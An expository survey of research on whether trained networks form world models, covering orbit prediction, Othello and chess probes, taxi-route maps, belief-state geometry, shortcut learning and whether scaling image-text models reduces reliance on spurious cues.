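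The network learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the token lists of the network released by Vafa and colleagues for a direction that matched the true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of 0.86. Because the bins run evenly from −50 to 50 AU, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When plotted with these learned coordinates, a circular orbit breaks up into four fuzzy clouds.

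To find out what would improve the map, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points moving back and forth along a line in sine waves. With $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ bins, the map's error followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the data cuts the error by 55%, while doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2.5. With ten times as many bins, the model needs about 14 times as much data to form an equally good map. Using more numbers to represent each token helped only up to about eight.

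The formula comes from runs with at most about 100,000 tokens and 1,024 bins, and it does not hold at the scale of the orbit experiment. For 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, it gives an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. Orbits differ from sine waves, but progress on sine waves also slowed markedly when Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. More data improved the map at first and then helped much less.

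They call a poor map a deal breaker, because computing the force requires the distance. That seems too strong, since they measured only the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, and they grant that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form. The network also predicts the next position to within 1% of the positions' overall spread, so it must recover fine detail somewhere.

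### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

The obvious remedy is to feed in the coordinates themselves instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, so the predicted planet soon crashes into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins at every amount of data.

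Even in these networks, how well the force was encoded depended on the length of the input. With the previous 100 positions as input, a linear probe could read out the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian world model. When they cut the input to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results.

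A short calculation explains the reversal. If the time step $\Delta t$ is small, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM(\Delta t)^2}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\vec r_t,$$

where $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the star's pull. A network that sees only two positions has too few points to fit an ellipse by eye, so to speak, and has to supply the pull. With 100 positions, it can extend the curve.

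This only works because every star in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the strength of its star's pull. In the original data, where the stars' masses vary tenfold, the network would need at least a third position. The tracks with half-yearly observations would be a bigger problem. A planet 0.3 AU from a star like the sun orbits every 60 days, so it goes around three times between observations. The force at one observation is then of little direct use for predicting the next position, but the ellipse and the period still determine it.

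### Kepler was not wrong

The planets in these data move in ellipses. For a single planet and a fixed star, Kepler's laws and Newton's give exactly the same tracks. Vafa and colleagues produced the tracks by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time without computing a force. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible KL divergence by continuing ellipses, and nothing in its training favours computing forces.

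The two accounts also contain the same information about the present. For an orbit in a plane, and leaving out the planet's mass, Newton's state is five numbers, two for position, two for velocity and one for the star's mass. Kepler's is also five numbers, which give the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, the period, and the planet's place on the ellipse. Anyone with one list can compute the other, so a network that encoded Kepler's numbers would have recovered the true state, up to a nonlinear change of coordinates.

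When there is a finite set of states, the inductive bias probe checks only whether two inputs share a state, so the network's encoding makes no difference. In the orbit experiment, the probe depends on how close states are, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Two points on opposite sides of the same orbit are far apart in Newton's coordinates but differ in only one of Kepler's five numbers. A network that represents orbits as ellipses might well give similar answers for both points, which would lower its score on the probe.

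This defence has a gap, though, because Liu and colleagues did not show that Vafa and colleagues' network had learned the ellipses. They found them in their own networks, which had continuous coordinates and simpler data. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu describes the original network as Keplerian but mentions that this leaves out the details of tokenisation. According to the joint paper, those details are why the original network lacked even a good map.

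Even a perfect Keplerian network would fail on some problems that Newton's laws can solve. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's laws imply that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, and they can be used to calculate its path in advance. A network that continues ellipses would keep predicting the circular orbit until it received new positions that departed from it. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) gives more familiar examples of problems that Newton's laws made it possible to solve, such as the flight of a cannonball, the tides, and sending a satellite to the moon. The orbit network's training data contained no problems like these.

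### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue instead that the network did encode the force but that fine-tuning overwrote it.

A linear probe fitted to a later layer of the unchanged trained network gave readings that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 test sets from outside the training range, against 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Its later layers had changed a great deal, and speed and distance had become harder to read from them. This may be because every star in the fine-tuning data had the mass of the sun, so training on them did little to preserve what the network had learned about other systems.

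This is good evidence that the original network contained more physics than its force predictions suggested. It also weakens the claim that the poor map of tokens was fatal, since the later layers evidently made up for much of it. But it does not show that the network had found Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for about 83% of the variation in the force, less than the roughly 90% that Liu and colleagues could read from their ellipse-fitting network. A network that follows an ellipse has to keep track of the planet's distance from the star, and therefore also carries information about the force. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted was $1/r^2$ plus an unexplained function of distance and the star's mass, which is closer to Newton's law than the earlier formulas but still differs from it.

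It also does not refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked how the network learns new tasks rather than what a probe can find in it. Scientists who want to reuse such a network would often fine-tune it. If fine-tuning destroys the physics in the network, that physics is of little use to them, though a gentler method might preserve it.

### More data or better assumptions

Vafa and colleagues trained their main network at one size and on one amount of data, so their experiment can't show how the results change with scale. Training on 20 billion tokens was not enough to make this network generalise according to one of the simplest laws in physics.

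The summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for general readers makes a stronger claim, that the key is a few simple assumptions and not more data or larger models. The experiments support the claim about assumptions, since changing the form of the coordinates, adding noise and shortening the input made far more difference than using longer token lists. They give less support to the claim about larger models, because the sine-wave networks had only two layers. Vafa and colleagues also cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

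More data of the same kind could not have settled the matter, since Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws both fit all of it, but more varied data might. Liu suggests training on a wider range of tasks, because Newton's laws also cover chaotic systems, such as three stars of similar mass, which follow no fixed ellipses. Huh and colleagues expect this pressure from more tasks to drive convergence. Neither orbit study tested it, so their results count against scale only if scale means more data of the same kind.

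The assumptions also came from people who already knew Newton's law. Liu and colleagues tried an input of two positions because the law is a second-order equation, in which position and velocity determine what happens next. Someone studying an unknown law would usually choose the input length by predictive error. Here that would have led them to a longer input, because the networks with longer inputs predicted better, even though they had learned ellipses instead of Newton's law.

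## Board games, street maps and other test worlds

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions both fitted the orbit data, so researchers could disagree about which hidden state the network should have learned. Board games mostly avoid this problem because the rules and the moves played determine which piece is on which square. Researchers can therefore check whether a network trained only on lists of moves has learned to represent the board.

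### Finding the board in a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the moves of 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. Each move was represented by a token for one of the 60 squares outside the centre. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

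On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% before training. It had not just memorised games. When the researchers trained another network without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% they misclassified in an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes, with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7% in the network's best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network.

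In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour. The network predicts the moves of both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" a turn later, so no single direction in the network's representation stands for "black". A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right for 99.6% of them. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

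### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a probe

A successful probe shows that a network's internal numbers contain enough information to work out the board position, but not that the network uses a representation of the board. If the network finds legal moves with hundreds of separate rules of thumb, a probe might combine their results into a board position even if the network never does.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues took a position and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat this at several layers because later layers partly restored its original colour. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the board with that disc's colour changed. If that board allowed ten moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them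 plus the legal moves that were missing.

Over 1,000 positions, the edited network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. On another 1,000 altered boards, editing reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These boards could never arise in a legal game, so the network can't have memorised what follows them.

These edits are experiments on the network, so they are stronger evidence than probes, just as setting how much people exercise is more informative than observing it. If the board that the probe found were only a by-product, we would not expect changing it to alter the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the network's internal numbers. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10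 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

Editing the network's internal board can't show whether the network also has other ways of finding legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so the network may have a quicker way to find legal moves. It still used the board in late positions, since edits there left an average of only 0.112 errors.

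Later work extended the result to other networks and to the rules of Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe worked even on a network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. The features they agreed on also matched the true board, although all seven models learned from the same game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, as well as three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and playing out of turn. This suggests that the network encodes something about how the board is allowed to change, although the evidence again comes from probes.

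### Different boards with the same legal moves

A network could predict legal moves very well with a poor representation of the game's state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the rule "any column is allowed" gives a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it ignores the board. Two different states can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before the difference between them matters.

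Vafa and colleagues looked for this kind of merging in their 2025 study. In their simplest test world, a walker on a line of up to five positions can step left, step right or stay put, but can't step off either end. The three middle positions of a five-position line allow the same three moves, but they are different states. For example, a walker can take two steps left from position 3 but not from position 2.

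They trained five types of network on the line and on Othello, then applied the inductive bias probe from the orbit experiment. This time the tasks randomly labelled each state 0 or 1. One score measures whether the fine-tuned copies give the same answer for different sequences that lead to the same state. The other measures whether they give different answers for different states. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative one.

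On the line, both scores fell as the number of positions grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling states apart, the lowest scores of the five trained networks. The results for Othello were as follows:

| Network | Treats the same board alike | Tells apart boards with the same legal moves | Tells apart boards with different legal moves |
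|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were worse at telling boards apart when the boards allowed the same moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks extrapolate based on which moves are legal rather than on the board itself. Most of the networks' top moves were legal. The paper's main text puts the share at about 90%, but its detailed results give 99.2–99.9%.

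The merging is real but partial, since scores of around 0.5 are well above zero. The test is also narrow, because it used 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of the same moves. Boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike in other ways, which could explain the merging.

Another experiment in the same study points the other way. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three further tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was 96% accurate on that task, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. It evidently carried over a lot about the board. Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, with correlations of up to 0.96. However, they list the correlations without signs. Recomputing them from the published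 scores gives about −0.96, −0.65 and −0.48 for accuracy on the three tasks, so the networks with higher scores did *worse*. (The largest of these depends heavily on one untrained network.)

### Why a network learns squares it doesn't need yet

The most recent work on the dispute explains how both sides could be partly right. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask why a network would represent a square that has no effect on which moves are legal next. They divide the training signal into three parts:

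- The direct part rewards whatever helps predict the very next move.
- Pre-caching rewards information at one point in the sequence that helps with later predictions, because a transformer can look back at its earlier calculations.
- Circuit sharing arises because the network uses the same weights at every point in the sequence. If a calculation is useful on move 30, the network will also carry it out on move 10.

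Rofin and colleagues retraced the training of an Othello network and measured how much each of three parts of the training contributed to the network's representation of each square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two contributions were positive. The total contribution was 4–10 for these squares and 12–19 for squares that affected the next move (95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units). Probes could read the irrelevant squares better than chance but less well than the relevant ones, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

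So the network learns the whole board, but less reliably where the next move doesn't depend on it. Because of the increase with depth, a test's result can also depend on which layers it uses. The last layers need to contain only what determines the next move, so a test that relies on them may show merged boards even if earlier layers keep the boards distinct.

### Chess networks against a hostile opponent

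Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a stricter test, calling a network sound if its top move is legal in every position that legal play can reach. They trained 24 chess networks on six sets of games, some made up of random games and others of games played by people or strong chess programs. In ordinary games, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time.

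The researchers then had different opponents play white against each network, making only legal moves but trying to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent chose the move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound, and against most of them, at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game.

More training data helped networks avoid illegal moves against weak opponents but hardly at all against the strongest. An opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal move in 95% of games against networks trained on next-token prediction with 500,000 random games, 85% with 2 million and 67% with 10 million. For the strongest opponent, the rates were 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2%.

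The network trained on 16 million human games did much better in games that began with openings from its training data, where the strongest opponent beat it just under 40% of the time. When games began with 30 random moves by each player, that opponent beat it 86% of the time. Many networks also became unreliable in games longer than any in their training data, which shouldn't happen if they relied only on the position of the pieces.

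Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks used the board that a linear probe found. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move barely made it sounder. In another test, an opponent tried to make the probe misread the board. Most of the illegal moves that the opponent provoked from the large-data networks were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the networks played those moves even though their internal numbers contained enough information to rule them out.

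This result could be consistent with the Othello edits, because the two studies looked at different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network can no longer use it in further calculations, and they compared the probe with the predictions instead of editing the board. Their results are good evidence that the board in the last layer has little influence on the move, but the network might still use a board in its middle layers.

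### Taxi routes and an impossible Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used taxi trips to test whether a network could learn a map from directions alone. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and took the start and end of each trip from New York's taxi records. Each training sequence consisted of the two intersections followed by the directions to drive, such as north or east.

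Some of the routes were the shortest paths between the two points. Others were the shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, which imitated traffic. The rest were random walks through the streets. The best networks had 89 million adjustable numbers for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two kinds of route.

For new pairs of intersections, 96–99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from its last layer 91% of the time.

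Two further tests compared whole sequences of turns instead of single turns. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the network should accept the same directions from there. If they reach different corners, it should find the directions that are possible from one but not the other. The researchers also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

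| Training routes | Training tokens | Treats the same place alike | Finds directions that distinguish places | Valid routes with a 1% chance of detour per turn | With a 10% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

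The shortest-path sequences have about 40 tokens on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each token, about two thirds of them would include no detour. That is close to the 69% that stayed valid, which suggests that almost any detour made the route invalid.

The streets needed after a detour probably appear in many other training routes. But the network would have had to combine streets from different trips to use them, and predicting shortest paths didn't require that. Random walks contain wrong turns and roundabout routes, so predicting them depends much more on the current position than on the usual way to a destination.

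The random-walk network also had the most data, which could explain some of its advantage. However, the network trained on paths with traffic was no better with detours than the shortest-path network, even though it was much larger and had 14 times as much data. The kind of route therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their algorithm added a new street only when the directions couldn't be followed on the real ones. Even for the random-walk network, the result included streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between them. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so scattered errors don't explain the impossible streets. These streets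 probably appear because the algorithm forces directions that follow no single map onto one, not because the network contains a map of an impossible city.

They found the same effect of training data in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games did well on both tests of continuations and played nearly perfectly after detours. A network trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed at the first detour. But it had learned from only about 110,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other, so it is hard to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the kind of games.

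### Predicting the whole future

In Othello the moves determine the board, but in many worlds an observer can only estimate the hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers encode the correct probabilities for the possible hidden states, which they call the belief state. If $b(s)$ is the probability of hidden state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state $s'$ after the symbol $x$:

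$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(x,s'\mid s)}{P(x)},$$

where $P(x,s'\mid s)$ is the chance that the process produces $x$ and moves to $s'$ when it is in $s$, and $P(x)$ is the chance of $x$ given the current belief state.

One of their examples is a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which step comes next. After 01, the observer can be certain that the next digit is random, because no other position in the cycle fits. After 10, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. After either pair, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 1.

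The odds differ for the digit after that. After 01 it is certainly 0, while after 10 it has a 75% chance of being 1. An observer who treats 01 and 10 as the same state predicts the next digit equally well but predicts later digits worse. Predicting the whole future therefore requires distinguishing more states than predicting the next token does.

This argument is a proof for a network that passes only a summary of the past from one step to the next, because the network can't recover a distinction once the summary has lost it. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it might merge the two cases and separate them again later. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim as a hypothesis for transformers.

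The researchers first tested a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the final layer of the trained transformer reproduced the fractal closely. The map also worked when they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared.

The second process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-digit predictions (R² of 0.31), which suggests that the transformer encoded more than those predictions. No single layer contained the full pattern,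 which appeared when the researchers combined all the layers. The final layer had lost distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next digit, as with the irrelevant squares in Othello.

This is the clearest success in any of these test worlds, because theory predicted a detailed and unlikely pattern in advance. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states, so they have not shown that the transformer uses them. Good prediction also doesn't require this form of representation. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly, so something about ordinary training must favour the linear form.

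The method also recovers less than the true hidden structure in some cases. Shai and colleagues expect the network to encode the belief states of the smallest process that could produce the data. When a new coin is drawn from the bag for every toss, that process is a single fair coin.

*MetaOthello* (2026) comes closer to combining the two kinds of test world. It trains networks on games played under different versions of the Othello rules, so the rules become a hidden variable. Some sequences of moves are legal under two versions but lead to different boards, so the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the moves each board allows. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board for one version changed predictions for the standard game about as well as editing the standard one did, which suggests that the network uses a single shared representation to predict moves. It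 is unclear how one representation could encode two different boards at once.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these cases, researchers knew the hidden state and looked for it. Kumar and colleagues instead asked how well a network organises what it has learned. Each of their networks draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because there are so few inputs, the researchers could display what each unit computes as a picture.

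One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the networks that generated them mutate. The researchers converted this network into standard layers without changing what it computed, then trained a second network conventionally to draw the same skull.

They describe the conventional network's representation as both fractured into disconnected pieces and entangled. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. The evolved network came much closer to handling each regularity once and keeping it separate from the others. Changing its weights varied the picture in more meaningful ways.

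The comparison proves that a perfect output doesn't guarantee a well-organised network, as did the elephant-shaped representation of Braun and colleagues. But it is weak evidence about large models, because a network that draws one picture has only one task, and the argument for convergence relies on many tasks to rule out bad solutions. The network is also trained on every pixel, so the comparison can't test whether the disorder leads to errors on new inputs.

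The choice of picture may also favour the evolved network. Visitors to Picbreeder found the skull by building on simpler pictures that already had regularities such as symmetry, while the conventional network had to reproduce the finished picture directly. Kumar and colleagues don't blame conventional training in general, and they expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce the same disorder. They hypothesise that large models have the same problem. The skull gives a reason to suspect this but doesn't test it.

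### What separates the successes from the failures

Training data that cover many unusual situations seem to help most. Random games and random walks led to better results than championship games and shortest paths, because they often put the network in states that sensible players and drivers avoid. Chess is a partial exception. With 500,000 training games of each kind, the network trained on random play made an illegal move in 95% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 82% for the network trained on high-quality play. But the chess test requires only that the network's top move be legal, which is easier for a network that strongly favours a few moves, while the taxi and Othello tests check all the continuations that a network accepts.

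How well a network learns a hidden distinction also depends on how soon that distinction affects the data. Networks learn the state of squares that determine the next move better than that of squares that matter later, and they partly merge positions on a line that allow the same steps. The gravitational force in the orbit experiments is an extreme case, because a network can predict every position without computing the force.

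Results also depended on the kind of test. Probes usually found the hidden state, and in Othello the edits worked too. Networks did worse when they faced detours or hostile opponents, and the inductive bias probe gave mixed results when they had to learn something new. A study that only probes for the hidden state is therefore likely to give a more favourable picture than one that changes the conditions.

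None of these experiments varied the size of the network over a wide range, so they provide little evidence about the effect of model size. They show that more data of the same kind can leave serious gaps in what a network learns. Random games and walks might fill some of these gaps, but producing them requires either knowing the rules already or being free to try things out. Most data about the real world are more like the taxi routes, because people rarely act at random.

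## Shortcut learning and whether scale removes it

A network can also predict well from something that merely accompanies what it should recognise. One network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues recount in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it had learned to recognise the hospitals, for example from a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. The network could combine this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make fairly good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

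Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new data from the training source but fails when conditions change. Researchers had long known about such cases under names like "dataset bias". In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network sorted new pictures easily when the shapes were in their usual corners, but did no better than chance once they moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer in training, and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

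### When the background beats the animal

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels. The two are equally common in its training photographs, and 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. The network always recognises the background but can identify the animal from its shape 93% of the time, and errors from the two cues are independent. If it can use only one cue, it should use the background, which gives the right answer more often in these photographs.

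It predicts better with both. Independent cues combine by adding their log odds, which are

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94\ \text{},\qquad \log\frac{0.93}{0.07}\approx 2.59\ \text{(shape)}.$$

When the cues agree, the best possible network is 99.6% sure of its label. When they disagree, the background outweighs the shape, so the network gives a cow on a beach a 59% probability of being a camel. It therefore labels every cow on sand a camel, even though it uses shape. Training still favors learning shape, because using shape as well as background halves the average training loss, from 0.29 to 0.14 bits per photograph.

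More photographs of the same kind let the network estimate the two percentages more precisely, but the background remains the stronger cue, at 95% against 93% for shape. More varied photographs can change the result. If the match between animal and background falls to 80%, the background's log odds drop to 1.39, and the network gives a cow on sand a 77% probability of being a cow when it reads the shape correctly. Lowering the match to 80% would take half a million extra photographs with random backgrounds for every million ordinary ones. About 47,000 would be enough to lower it to 93%, where the two cues are equally strong.

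A larger model could get the same benefit without new data if it read shapes better. At 97%, shape has log odds of 3.48 and outweighs a background that matches 95% of the time. (More ordinary photographs could also help in this way, if the network just needed more practice at reading shapes.)

Two shortcuts together are much harder to overcome than one. Suppose that fences accompany cows and palm trees accompany camels, also 95% of the time and independently of the ground. When the ground and the object both point to the wrong animal, their combined log odds in favor of that animal are 5.89. The network can outweigh them only if it can identify the animal from its shape more than 99.7% of the time, so improving that accuracy from 93% to 97% would still leave the answer wrong.

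### Models that tie on the test

The model in this example relies on the background because the background predicts better. Often, though, several rules predict equally well, and something other than predictive fit determines which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the training source.

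They contrast underspecification with cases where the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, surgeons draw ink around skin lesions that they consider cancerous. The ink reflects the surgeon's judgement, so the best predictor on such pictures has to use it, and we would expect every well-trained network to have the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right structure may be among the candidates that perform equally well, but the training procedure has no way to pick it out.

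A standard model of epidemics shows how large the differences can be. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ the average number of days that someone stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and the case counts reveal only this difference. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the model's equations give:

| β per day | D in days | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
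|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

In D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic simulations, the learner had the correct equations, but its forecast still depended on its starting value for $D$, the length of time patients stay infectious. Later case counts or a study measuring $D$ would show which forecast was right.

They found the same problem in real genetic data. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so any one can stand in for the others. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different representatives of each group of variants. The predictors did about equally well on people like those in the mostly British training data. Their performance differed much more on participants the study classed as non-British, and how well a predictor did on the British group was only weakly related to how well it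 did on the non-British group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

Fifty large image networks that differed only in their random seed all scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, but their performance under distribution shift varied substantially.

### A preference for the easier cue

When several fits match the data equally well, a preference for simple ones can determine which a network learns. Huh and colleagues expect this preference to drive convergence. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to sort the pictures. The trained networks did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the digits, but their performance hardly changed when the photographs were shuffled.

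In experiments on artificial data, networks could rely on a simpler cue even when it predicted less accurately. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that cue allows. In one data set, the simplest cue needed one piece and was right at most 95% of the time, while each of the others needed four pieces and was always right. Networks relied only on the simplest cue, although they can learn four-piece cues quickly.

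A network could therefore rely on background instead of shape even when the background matches the label in only 80% of images, if grass is much easier to detect than the outline of a cow. Shah and colleagues prove their result only for small networks on one simplified data set, and they conjecture that the bias toward simple features causes failures in real data.

If networks share this bias, they should also share shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much the accuracy of 89 image models depended on accompanying cues in each class of objects. Across classes, this dependence had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Similar training data could also explain this correlation.

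### Model size and spurious cues

The broadest test of whether larger models avoid shortcuts is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026). It covers 194 public models that, like CLIP, learn to match images with captions, and that range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

In one test, models classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blonde men are rare. In another, they classified cars as typical of the city or the country. Each picture combined a car with a city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. In both tests, the score was the model's accuracy on the group it handled worst, which in the car test might be pickup trucks beside a traffic light in a city.

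| Test | Possible shortcuts | Rank correlation with model size | Rank correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Not controlled | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair colour | Gender | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Type of car | Background and second object | 0.05 | 0.41 |

In the cow and camel calculation, better shape-reading can overcome one strong shortcut much more easily than two, which suggests one reason for the pattern. On the car test, larger models were clearly better when both cues pointed to the right answer (a correlation with size of 0.52), but barely better when both pointed to the wrong one (0.16). With differently worded prompts, the correlation between size and the worst-group score was 0.19 instead of 0.05, which is still weak.

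Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Larger models did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but scored 4.2 points lower on average on the car test. This is weak evidence that size does harm, because the comparisons overlap (they include every pair of sizes within 11 series of models) and much of the fall comes from one line of models, SigLIP. From the smallest to the largest model, the car test score fell in all five SigLIP series. Among the other six series, it rose by 6–8 points in four, stayed the same in one and fell by 46 points in one.

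The correlation with the amount of data is also less encouraging than it looks, because models trained on very little data could hardly recognise anything. Among models trained on unfiltered web images from one source, the average score on the car test rose from 21% with 13 million images to 62% with a billion. With 12.8 billion it was 61%, even though ImageNet accuracy had risen from 54% to 75%.

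Careful selection of the data may help more. Models trained on one curated set of about 2 billion images averaged 79% on the car test, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the models also differed in design. Models trained on another curated set of 2 billion images averaged 63%, about the same as those trained on a loosely filtered set.

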